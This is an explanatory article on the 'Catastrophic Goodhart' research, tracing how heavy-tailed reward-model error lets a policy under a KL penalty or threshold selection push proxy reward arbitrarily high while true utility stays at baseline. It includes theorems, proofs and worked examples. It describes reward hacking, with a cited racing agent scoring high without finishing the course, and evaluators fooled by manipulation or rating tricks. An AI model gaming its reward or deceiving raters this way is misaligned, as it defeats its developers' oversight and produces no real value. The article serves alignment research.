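# Catastrophic Goodhart: the heavy-tailed error argument from forum posts to a NeurIPS paper

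## The question, the terms and the sequence of publications

Catastrophic Goodhart is a failure that can occur when someone optimizes a system for an imperfect measure of quality. The measured score grows without limit, while the quality the designers wanted stays, on average, where it was before optimization. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa introduced the name in May 2023 in posts on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. In 2024 they applied the idea to a standard method for training chatbots on human judgements. With Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, they then turned it into a paper for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

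Developers cannot write down what they want from a language model as a formula, so they train a second model to score its answers, and those scores are always somewhat wrong. As a safeguard, they penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether this safeguard is enough to get good outcomes from a faulty score. Their answer depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. If the errors are heavy-tailed (roughly, if huge errors are far more common than a bell curve would suggest), some models can stay arbitrarily close to the starting point and earn arbitrarily high scores while being no better than before. However, they think ordinary training is more likely to lead to a different outcome.

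### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces an answer by repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities and adding it to the text. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the language model is called a *policy*, a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

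Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text, called the *base policy*. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. A common assumption, which *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) also adopts, is that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. The formula sets no upper limit on scores. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

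The reward model inherits the gaps in its data and the biases of the people who did the comparing. To reason about the resulting errors, Kwa and his co-authors attach three numbers to every output. *True utility*, V, is what the designer wants. *Proxy reward*, U, is the score that training optimizes. The *error*, X, is the difference U − V, so that

U = X + V.

If an answer is worth 2 and the reward model scores it at 5, the error is 3. When outputs are drawn at random from the base policy, the value, score and error are all random variables, and the argument is about the shapes of their distributions. As an example of U and V diverging, Kwa and colleagues cite an agent that learned to play a racing video game from a badly chosen reward and reached a high score without ever completing the course.

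The equation assumes nothing, because X is defined as U minus V. The assumptions are about how X behaves. The most important is that X is independent of V, which means that knowing an answer's quality doesn't help predict the error in its score. In the first of the 2023 posts, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa conceded that the world might more naturally contain pairs of U and V, with X an artificial quantity that "doesn't make sense to single out", but they still thought the framing was fairly natural.

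### The penalty for moving away

In RLHF the developers look for the policy π that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

E[U(π)] is the average proxy reward of the outputs that π produces, π₀ is the base policy, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

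where the sum runs over all outputs x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that the base policy has only two answers to some prompt, a plain one that it gives 90% of the time and a flattering one that it gives 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores them 1 and 3. The average reward is 1.2. If training shifts the policy to an even split, the average reward rises to 2.0. The divergence from the base policy is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, about 0.51 nats. β is the amount of reward deducted per nat of divergence. With β = 1 the objective is 2.0 − 0.51 = 1.49, higher than the base policy's 1.2, which carries no penalty. With β = 2 it is 0.98, lower than the base policy's. The calculation doesn't include V, so the penalty is the same whether the flattering answer is actually better or only scores higher.

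KL divergence is also asymmetric. A policy that always gave the flattering answer would have a divergence of 2.30 nats, while one that always gave the plain answer would have a divergence of only 0.11. If the new policy could produce an output that the base policy never could, the divergence would be infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) notes that the penalty weighs heavily on actions the base policy never takes, but does not force the new policy to keep taking all the old ones. For a full language model, the authors define the divergence by comparing the two policies' next-token distributions and averaging over the texts that the trained policy reaches. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen target.

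In other areas of reinforcement learning, limits on KL divergence keep a policy near the data used for its latest update, so that estimates of which actions are better remain reliable. In RLHF, according to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose is to contain the reward model's errors, because outputs near the base policy resemble those the reward model learned from, and its scores there should be accurate enough to guide training. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* gives a second purpose, preserving the model's command of language. The hope that staying near the base policy contains errors has some experimental support. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true utility rises at first but falls when a policy moves too far in pursuit of a flawed reward, a pattern called *overoptimization*.

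The question does not cover every kind of reinforcement learning on language models. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF that training on verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a check of the answer, also uses regularization but follows different practices.

### Goodhart's law and noisy measures

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This slogan covers several mechanisms, which Scott Garrabrant sorted into four. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the simplest, *regressional* Goodhart, in which the measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects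 for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relation, and in adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals breaks it.

Regressional Goodhart need not do much harm. Suppose true utility V and error X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among outputs with a proxy reward of 4, the average true utility and the average error are both 2. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead, the average true utility drops to 0.8 and the average error rises to 3.2. In both cases the score overstates the quality, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. This calculation relies on the normal distribution. Thomas recalls in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that he first met it as an objection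 to gloomier readings of Goodhart's law and later came to find it "a little too rosy".

The 2023 posts deliberately cover only regressional Goodhart. In a reply to a reader, one of the authors called extremal Goodhart more important overall, but thought it more interesting to show that optimization can fail even when error is unrelated to utility. The same reader objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up where one began is not very bad. The authors were alluding to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network entirely loses one skill while learning another, not to a global catastrophe. They added that an alignment technique that leaves the model no better aligned than the base model is a bad outcome for a developer. The objection to the word is fair, because the theorems describe optimization that achieves nothing and do not prove that it leads to disaster.

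### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. The argument depends on how fast the probability of a large value shrinks as the value grows. Three distributions show how much this rate can vary.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ |
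| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x equal to 1/x³ (for x above 1) | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

At a value of 5, the exponential and the power law give similar probabilities, but at 20 the probabilities differ by a factor of about 60,000. Doubling the value always divides the power law's probability by eight, whereas it squares the exponential's already small probability. The tail is therefore hard to identify from a modest sample, because the middle of the data gives little information about it.

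A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(ax) · Pr(X > x) grows to infinity for every a > 0. Distributions that don't meet this condition, such as the normal and the exponential, are *light-tailed*. Power-law and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists wealth, financial returns and the sensor errors of navigating robots among the real examples. Some of the theorems require stronger conditions than this definition.

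Heavy tails also change what a large total is likely to consist of. If two strangers have an extraordinary combined height, both are probably tall, but if their combined wealth is extraordinary, one is probably very rich and the other ordinary. Proxy reward is the sum of error and utility, so when the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score may be nearly all error.

Tails matter to the KL penalty for a related reason. A policy can make a rare output much more common with only a small increase in KL divergence. If the base policy produces an output once in a million tries and the new policy produces it once in a thousand, the divergence rises by only about 0.006 nats. The gain in proxy reward depends on how high such rare outputs score, and so on the tail of the score distribution.

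Strictly speaking, no real language model can have heavy-tailed reward, because it accepts only texts of limited length. There are finitely many such texts, so their rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. This is reasonable in practice, but it makes heavy-tailedness a judgement about fit rather than a yes-or-no property.

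### From the first post to the conference

The argument reached its published form in about nineteen months.

- On 9 May 2023 Thomas and Kwa posted *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and on 15 May they followed it with the proofs, in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.
- On 15 May 2024 came *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, with an appendix three days later.
- In July 2024 the work became a paper, now with Garriga-Alonso as third author. The first arXiv version of *Catastrophic Goodhart* dates from 19 July, and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, lists the paper in its 2024 programme.
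- The revised arXiv version bears the date 8 November 2024 and the NeurIPS label.
- NeurIPS scheduled the poster for 11 December 2024.

The argument about the KL penalty therefore dates from 2024. In 2023 Thomas and Kwa modelled optimization as *threshold selection*, which draws outputs from a fixed distribution and keeps only those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. They asked what happens to average true utility as t rises. They mentioned KL divergence in the first post only as a caveat, noting Gao and colleagues' finding that, for the same amount of optimization, reinforcement learning moves much further from its starting point than best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

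In both the 2023 and 2024 arguments, proxy reward soars while true utility does not improve, but the arguments concern opposite extremes of divergence. In the 2023 argument, keeping only the top thousandth of outputs gives a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats, and the divergence grows without limit as the threshold rises. The 2024 argument concerns policies whose divergence shrinks towards zero. The 2023 proofs also require error and utility to be independent, an assumption that the authors came to regard as the weakest part of that work and that the 2024 result for heavy-tailed error does not need.

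## The 2023 theorems: selecting for a high score when error is independent

Thomas and Kwa started from the reassuring case in which true utility V and error X are independent and normally distributed. If both have mean 0, the average true utility of outputs with proxy reward t is

E[V | U = t] = t · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction doesn't depend on t, so average utility rises in a straight line with the score, however noisy the measure.

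This happens because the normal density falls by a larger factor with each step away from the centre. A score of 6 can consist of 3 points each of utility and error, or of 6 points of one and none of the other. With standard normal variables, the even split is about 8,000 times as likely as the lopsided one, so a high score nearly always contains a good share of utility. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), which fall by a smaller factor with each step. For a score of 100, the lopsided split is then about 63 times as likely as the even one, and a high score is almost all utility or almost all error. If V and X have the same distribution, these two outcomes are equally likely and average utility still rises. If the error has the heavier tail, the odds shift towards error as the score rises. Thomas and Kwa wanted to know when that shift eliminates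 the whole gain in utility.

### The two theorems

Their answer is two theorems about threshold selection, numbered 5 and 6 in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Both concern E[V | U ≥ t], the average true utility of outputs that score at least t, as t grows. Kwa and his co-authors suggest that threshold selection could describe an agent that picks at random among all the actions it considers good enough.

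Theorem 5 gives conditions under which average utility returns to its starting value, so that E[V | X + V ≥ t] tends to E[V]:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the error, the ratio Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. For some p > 1, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0.

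The 2 appears in the third condition because, when x is large, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is about twice the chance that a single draw does. A variable is therefore subexponential when a huge total almost always comes from one huge draw. Power laws, log-normal distributions and tails of the form e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1 all qualify. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because large totals come far more often from two middling draws than from one huge draw. The condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, but heavy-tailed distributions that fail it are hard to construct.

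The fourth condition requires more than a heavier tail for the error. An output with V above t adds more than t to the sum being averaged, so such outputs have to become rare quickly enough to offset their high utility. Suppose Pr(X > x) = 1/x³. If Pr(V > x) = 1/x^3.5, nearly all high-scoring outputs get their high scores from error, but the few others have such high utility that the average still grows without limit, at a rate of about 1.4√t. If Pr(V > x) = 1/x⁴, the average tends to 8/3, twice its starting value of 4/3. Average utility returns to its starting value only when V's exponent is above 4.

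Theorem 6 gives conditions for success. E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit if X and V are again independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to 0. The last condition means that X's tail eventually falls faster than any exponential, without large jumps. Normal errors satisfy it. V can have any tail, including one much lighter than the error's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already proved this for normal and bounded errors, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* acknowledges.

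Neither Theorem 5 nor Theorem 6 covers an exponential error, which is light-tailed but whose ratio Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) stays at a constant above 0. If the error is exponential with mean 1 and utility is standard normal, average utility tends to 1 as the threshold rises, so selection helps, but only by a limited amount. So even when error and utility are independent, it is too simple to say that selection fails with heavy-tailed error and succeeds with light-tailed error.

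### A worked example

Let V be standard normal, so that average utility without selection is 0, and compare three kinds of independent error.

| Threshold t | E[V given U ≥ t], power-law error, Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 5.10 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 10.05 |
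| 100 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 50.01 |

With normal error, the average utility of the outputs that pass the threshold is about t/2. With power-law error, it is about 3/t once t is large. An output of utility v passes only if its error is at least t − v, which has probability 1/(t − v)³. For v small compared with t, this is roughly (1/t³)·(1 + 3v/t), so the output is only about 1 + 3v/t times as likely to pass as one with utility 0. At t = 100, an output with utility 2 is only about 6% more likely to pass. Averaging v with these weights gives 3/t times the variance of V, and that variance is 1.

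A score of 100 is about a one-in-a-million event with power-law error and practically impossible with normal error, so it is fairer to compare the two cases by the fraction of outputs kept than by a shared threshold. If the designer keeps the best-scoring tenth of outputs, average utility is about 1.3 with power-law error and 1.2 with normal error. If the designer keeps the best one in a million, it is 0.03 with power-law error and 3.5 with normal error. Light selection works about equally well in both cases, so its results don't show whether stronger selection is safe.

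A similar decline had appeared on LessWrong three days before the first of the two posts. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagined an official who ranks health programmes by their results in noisy trials. The quality of the programmes is standard normal, but the official doesn't know how noisy each trial was, and assumes that the noise levels follow a log-normal distribution. A very high result is then mainly a sign of a noisy trial. Expected quality peaks at 0.57, when the measured benefit is about 2.8, and falls for anything higher. The example also shows that heavy-tailed errors can arise even when the noise in each trial is normal, if the trials differ greatly in reliability.

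### Why utility falls back to its starting value

The proof of Theorem 5 begins by writing the average as a ratio of two integrals. With f for the probability density of V,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] = ∫ v·f(v)·Pr(X > t − v) dv / ∫ f(v)·Pr(X > t − v) dv.

Dividing both integrals by Pr(X > t) replaces the probability in each with

Q(v) = Pr(X > t − v) / Pr(X > t),

which is an output's chance of passing relative to that of an output with utility 0. If Q were 1 everywhere, the top integral would be E[V], the bottom one would be 1, and selection would have no effect on utility. So the task is to show that the places where Q differs from 1 stop mattering as t grows.

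Thomas and Kwa divide the possible values of V at three points, −h(t), h(t) and t − h(t). The function h must grow without limit, so that the middle of V's distribution eventually falls between −h(t) and h(t). But it must grow slowly enough that the error's tail is nearly flat over a distance of h(t), meaning that Pr(X > t − h(t)) / Pr(X > t) tends to 1. A textbook on heavy-tailed distributions by Foss, Korshunov and Zachary gives such a function for every subexponential error. For the power law above, h(t) = √t works. At t = 10,000, h is 100 and Q stays between 0.97 and 1.03 for every utility from −100 to 100.

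**Outputs with very low utility (V ≤ −h(t))** pass less often than average, so Q is between 0 and 1. Selection can at most remove their contribution to the mean of V. Since V has a finite mean, that contribution goes to zero as h(t) grows.

**Ordinary utility, between −h(t) and h(t).** Q is close to 1 throughout this region, so the distribution of V keeps its shape. The region contributes almost all of E[V].

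**Outputs with very high utility, V > t − h(t),** need little or no error to reach the threshold, so Q can be as large as 1/Pr(X > t). Their contribution is therefore at most ∫ v·f(v) dv over this region, divided by Pr(X > t). The integral weights each output by its utility, which is about t or more, so the theorem needs V's tail to be lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. Under that condition, the contribution tends to 0.

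**Moderately high utility, between h(t) and t − h(t).** An output in this region scores above t only if its error also exceeds h(t). If two independent subexponential errors add up to more than t, the chance that both exceed h(t) is negligible compared with the chance that one of them makes up nearly all of the sum. V has a lighter tail than X, so replacing one of the errors with V makes it even less likely that both exceed h(t).

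The published argument for this last region and the 2023 version contain the same mistake. Both treat t·Pr(V > z) / Pr(X > z) as bounded for all z above h(t). When z is close to h(t), the fourth condition makes the ratio of tails small compared with 1/h(t), but not necessarily compared with 1/t. The bound fails, for example, with the power-law error, a utility tail of 1/x⁵ and h(t) = log t. The theorem still holds because the reasoning for very high utilities also covers this region. As z grows, the contribution of utilities above z to the mean of V becomes negligible compared with Pr(X > z). Applying the comparison with two errors to that contribution, instead of to Pr(V > z), avoids the factor of t.

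A simpler version of the same division shows that the bottom integral tends to 1. The whole ratio therefore tends to E[V].

The proof of Theorem 6 is much shorter. Let c be any level of utility. An output with utility below c can pass only if its error exceeds t − c, while for an output with utility above c + 1 an error of t − c − 1 is enough. When the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the chance of the larger error shrinks toward zero relative to the chance of the smaller one as t rises. For a standard normal error, the chance of exceeding 5 is already less than 1% of the chance of exceeding 4. Some outputs have utility above c + 1 because V has no upper bound, so as t rises, outputs with utility below c make up a vanishing share of those that pass. The average utility of passing outputs therefore eventually exceeds c, and since this holds for every c, the average grows without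 bound.

### Independent error never makes selection harmful

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* ends with two exercises on the limits of these results. The first is to show that under independence E[V | X + V > t] is at least E[V] for every threshold t, whatever the tails. Suppose the error X has a fixed value x. An output then passes the threshold exactly when V > t − x, and discarding all the utilities below a cutoff can't lower their average. Because X and V are independent, knowing x doesn't change the distribution of V. The inequality holds for every x, so it also holds on average. The outcome of Theorem 5 is therefore the worst that can happen with independent error. A designer who selects too hard on such a score wastes effort but does no worse on average than with random outputs.

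The second exercise drops the independence assumption, and the task is to find an unbiased score that makes selection disastrous. In the solution, V has density ½·e^(−|v|), and every output with positive utility gets an exactly accurate score. For an output with negative utility v, the error is either v² − v or its negative, with equal probability, so the errors average out to zero at every level of utility. When the error is positive, an output with utility −10 scores 100. An output with utility 100 also scores 100, but the probability of a utility of 100 or more is ½·e^(−100), whereas the probability of a utility of −10 or below with a positive error is ¼·e^(−10). Nearly all outputs scoring 100 or more therefore have a utility of −10 or below. The average utility of outputs above this threshold is about −11, and it falls without limit as the threshold rises.

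### Judging alignment plans written by AI

Thomas and Kwa meant the theorems to apply to one proposal for making AI safe, in which AI systems write plans for alignment research and people rate them. Their 2023 post models this as drawing a random document of 10,000 bits on condition that its human rating is very high. V is the plan's real quality, U is the rating and X is the rater's mistake. Among alignment researchers, John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike about whether people can judge such plans much more easily than they can write them.

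In this model, if plan quality is light-tailed, the raters' errors must not be heavy-tailed, and if plan quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not be much heavier-tailed. Nobody knows which kind of tail plan quality has, so Thomas and Kwa recommend aiming for light-tailed errors. To the extent that the model is accurate, they argue, much of alignment consists of finding an evaluator that has light-tailed errors, can assess a very complicated subject, and isn't itself dangerous.

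A reader suggested averaging many independent ratings to smooth out the tail. For power-law errors, averaging raises the score at which selection starts to fail but doesn't prevent the failure. With the 1/x³ tail, averaging 100 ratings makes large errors 10,000 times rarer, but the tail still falls as 1/x³, so Theorem 5 still applies. The same reader pointed out that independent ratings are also hard to get, because people tend to fall for the same things.

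The post names two "really strong assumptions" in the model. One is that optimization works like selection above a threshold, although training a neural network favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to their scores. When a commenter pressed this point, one author replied that developers would have to engineer those tendencies deliberately to get utility rather than error. The author also noted that in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, true utility had risen and fallen in much the same pattern under reinforcement learning and selection. The other assumption, independence, drew heavier criticism.

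### The independence objection

Raising the threshold restricts attention to the most extreme scores, where independence is least believable, as the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in familiar circumstances, and worry about Goodhart's law because the connection may break in unfamiliar ones. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. An expert can usually judge an alignment proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In Kosoy's view, such a failure would look nothing like random noise added to the proposal's quality.

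The post advises anyone who relies on an evaluator either to have reason to think its errors are light-tailed, or to explain why the training process or a dependence between error and utility will work in their favour. Another commenter argued that if independence is unrealistic to begin with, only the explanation matters, and called what remained "almost a null advice". An assumption weaker than independence might not help either, because someone would still have to show that it holds in a realistic case.

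One author defended independence as a reasonable toy model. Some features of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a known technical problem. Others raise the rating for no good reason, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone. If these two kinds of feature vary separately, error and utility are roughly independent. The author also expected an extremely high error to come from something like a trick that makes the rater type a huge number, which needn't affect the plan's quality much either way. The post already included the caveat that plans with larger effects are probably harder to judge, which links the spread of the error to the spread of utility, though some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

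The defence works better for Theorem 5 than for Theorem 6. Independence makes Theorem 5's warning more striking, because selection fails even though nothing connects high error with low quality. But the reassurance in Theorem 6 depends on independence holding among the most extreme outputs, where Kosoy's objection is strongest. A designer who measured light-tailed errors on ordinary outputs would have little reason to rely on Theorem 6.

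In the discussion, the authors said they expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. They suggested that light-tailed error at every level of utility might be enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, provided V was reasonably well behaved. Kwa then found a counterexample, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* repeats in a footnote. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At every level of utility, the score is unbiased and the error is light-tailed.

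The limit of average utility is 1, not 0 as both the comment and the paper state. To score above a high threshold t, an output needs either a utility of at least t, which is extremely unlikely, or a utility v between −1 and 1 and an error of at least t − v. The chance of such an error is roughly proportional to e^(−(t − v)²/8), which increases with v. At t = 20, an output with v = 1 is more than 100 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0, and this ratio grows with t. The outputs that pass therefore concentrate just below v = 1, with an average utility of about 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

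Kwa's main point still holds after the correction. If the same normal error applied to every output independently of its utility, average utility would be about t/5, or 20 at a threshold of 100. Removing the error from all outputs with utility above 1 or below −1 makes the score more accurate, but average utility can then no longer rise above 1. The best outputs had reached the threshold partly because chance errors inflated their scores. Without those errors, they are passed over for mediocre outputs whose scores are still inflated. Kwa concluded that success under light-tailed error is fragile and happens "for the wrong reason".

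With a limit of 1, however, this isn't catastrophic Goodhart, because selection still improves on the starting average of 0. If the noisy outputs are instead those with utility between −2 and −1, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1, which is worse than picking outputs at random. Strong selection can therefore be harmful even when scores are unbiased and errors are light-tailed at every level of utility, which never happens when the errors are independent of utility.

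In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, Thomas and Kwa included a prediction market on whether anyone would strengthen the theorems or prove something about dependent error. *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, later proposed a formal account of Goodhart's law that does not assume independence.

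## The 2024 theorems: maximizing reward under a KL penalty

In threshold selection, nothing limits how far the selected outputs can depart from the base distribution. In RLHF, the KL penalty is supposed to limit this, so the 2024 paper required a different argument. It proves one fact about heavy-tailed distributions and one about light-tailed distributions, then applies both to language models. Another theorem covers the case in which the penalized objective does lead to high utility.

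### A large rise in the average for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 in *Catastrophic Goodhart* applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. For any number M, however large, and any positive ε, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε. When the theorem is applied to RLHF, Q is the distribution of proxy reward U for the base policy's outputs.

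The proof constructs P using a constant c and a threshold t much larger than c. Suppose for simplicity that Q has mean 0. Under Q, scores above t have a tiny probability, Pr(U > t). P raises this probability to c/t by multiplying the probability of every score above t by the same factor. It multiplies the probability of every other score by a factor slightly below 1, so that the total stays at 1.

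The first step is to find out how much the mean rises. The change moves a probability of c/t − Pr(U > t) from below the threshold to above it. Scores above t average more than t, and the others average less than 0, so the mean rises by more than

t · (c/t − Pr(U > t)) = c − t·Pr(U > t).

Since Q has a finite mean, t·Pr(U > t) tends to 0 as t grows, so the rise is at least about c for large t.

The second step is to find the divergence. All scores on the same side of t have the same ratio of new to old probability, so the divergence has only two terms:

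KL(P‖Q) = (1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / Pr(U ≤ t) ] + (c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / Pr(U > t) ].

The first term tends to 0 because both probabilities in it tend to 1. The second is at most (c/t)·ln[1/Pr(U > t)]. For a tail of exactly e^(−at), this bound would equal ac. A heavy tail eventually lies above e^(−at) for every positive a, so the second term eventually falls below ac for every such a. The divergence therefore tends to 0, and choosing any c above M proves the theorem.

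The KL penalty for making an output more common depends on the logarithm of its rarity, while the gain in expected reward depends on its score. A power-law example shows how quickly the gain outgrows the penalty. Suppose that Pr(U > t) = 1/t³ and that the new distribution gives scores above t a total probability of 1/t^0.8.

| Threshold t | Frequency of scores above t under Q | Frequency under P | Rise in the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
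|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 40 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,600 | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 63,000 | 24 | 0.00047 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 2.5 million | 60 | 0.000016 |

The mean rises without limit here because 1/t^0.8 shrinks a little more slowly than c/t. With a probability of 1/t, the rise would level off at 1.5, since scores above t average 1.5t. (The paper illustrates the theorem with a distribution that has the same kind of tail, and its caption gives the limit as 1, which is only the proof's lower bound.)

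The same construction fails with an exponential tail. If Pr(U > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm is t, so with a probability of c/t the divergence tends to c as t increases. The mean also rises by c, so each extra point of average reward adds one nat of divergence, however high the threshold. With a normal distribution, the logarithm is about t²/2, and the divergence grows without limit.

Researchers in risk analysis already knew the fact behind Theorem 1. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) consider an analyst who distrusts a model of future losses and calculates the worst expected loss among all models within some KL divergence of it. If the original model has a tail heavier than exponential, then however small the permitted divergence, some of these models have an infinite mean, so the worst expected loss is infinite. They treat the exponential distribution as the boundary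 case.

The power law in the table shows why. A distribution with Pr(U > x) = 1/x has an infinite mean, but its KL divergence from the distribution with Pr(U > x) = 1/x³ is only 2 − ln 3, or 0.90 nats. If a policy drew its score from the first distribution once in a thousand times and from the second otherwise, its average score would be infinite and its divergence from the second would be at most 0.0009 nats. Kruse and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is the wrong measure for such models and designed other measures. For RLHF, an infinite average at a finite divergence means that average reward minus β times the divergence has no upper limit, however large β is.

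### Light-tailed utility can barely move

Theorem 2 shows that if Q is instead light-tailed, any limit on the divergence also limits the mean of P, and the mean of P approaches the mean of Q as the divergence goes to 0.

For a given divergence, the distribution with the highest mean is found by multiplying the original probability of each value v by a factor proportional to e^(v/λ), for some positive λ. If the original distribution is light-tailed, the new mean is finite when λ is large enough. As the divergence shrinks, the factor approaches 1 and the mean returns to its original value. The published proof justifies this last step in one line, by appealing to continuity. "Light-tailed" must also be slightly stricter here than "not heavy-tailed", requiring the average of e^(av) to be finite for some positive a. Normal and exponential distributions both do this.

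Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, puts a number on the effect. If a reward is *sub-Gaussian* with variance σ², which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance, then no policy can change its average by more than

σ · √(2·KL).

For tails between normal and exponential, the bound has an extra term proportional to the divergence. Mroueh states these bounds for reward, but they hold for any numerical score assigned to the outputs, including true utility. If utility is standard normal under the base policy, a divergence of 0.012 nats can change its average by at most 0.16, and 0.000016 nats by at most 0.006.

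### From distributions of numbers to language models

Theorems 1 and 2 compare distributions of numbers, which matter for RLHF only if some policy produces them. Theorem 3 shows that if the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has average reward above M and KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

The theorem applies to environments where each action has a single possible result and the reward depends only on the final state. Generating text under RLHF meets both conditions. Adding a token to a text gives exactly one new text, and the reward model scores only the finished answer, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

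The proof starts by reweighting complete texts. Every text that scores above t becomes more likely by the factor in Theorem 1, and every other text becomes slightly less likely. Because the factor depends only on the score, texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities. The divergence between the distributions of original and reweighted texts therefore equals the divergence between their score distributions, which Theorem 1 shows can be made as small as desired.

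The second step turns the new distribution of texts into a policy. After any partial text, the policy picks each next token with the probability that it follows that partial text under the new distribution. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the text's new probability. The divergences at individual tokens add up, on average, to the divergence for complete texts, so the paper's per-token measure can't exceed that total.

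Theorem 3's condition that each action has one result is important because, where extreme rewards come from luck, there may be no policy that produces the reweighted distribution. In a lottery, for example, a player can buy more tickets but can't make the winning number more likely. The theorem doesn't cover an AI agent that trades shares or negotiates with people, since the same action can have different results. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions random environments as a possible next step.

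Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3 for the case where true utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, there are policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their divergence goes to 0. By Theorem 2, their average utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. In the last row of the table, the average score rises by 60 points, while average utility rises by at most 0.006 if utility is standard normal.

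This is catastrophic Goodhart, and it does not require error and utility to be independent. Theorem 2 limits the change in utility for every policy with a given divergence, no matter which outputs become more common. Even if the highest-scoring outputs were all excellent, the policy would produce them too rarely to raise average utility much. Such a policy would also be hard to recognize from its answers, since in the last row only one in 2.5 million comes from the extreme tail.

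### When the penalized optimum has high utility

As printed, Theorem 4, the positive result, assumes that error and utility are both light-tailed, that utility has no upper bound and that the distribution of U is continuous. It states that when the policy maximizes E[U(π)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), average utility grows without limit as β falls to 0.

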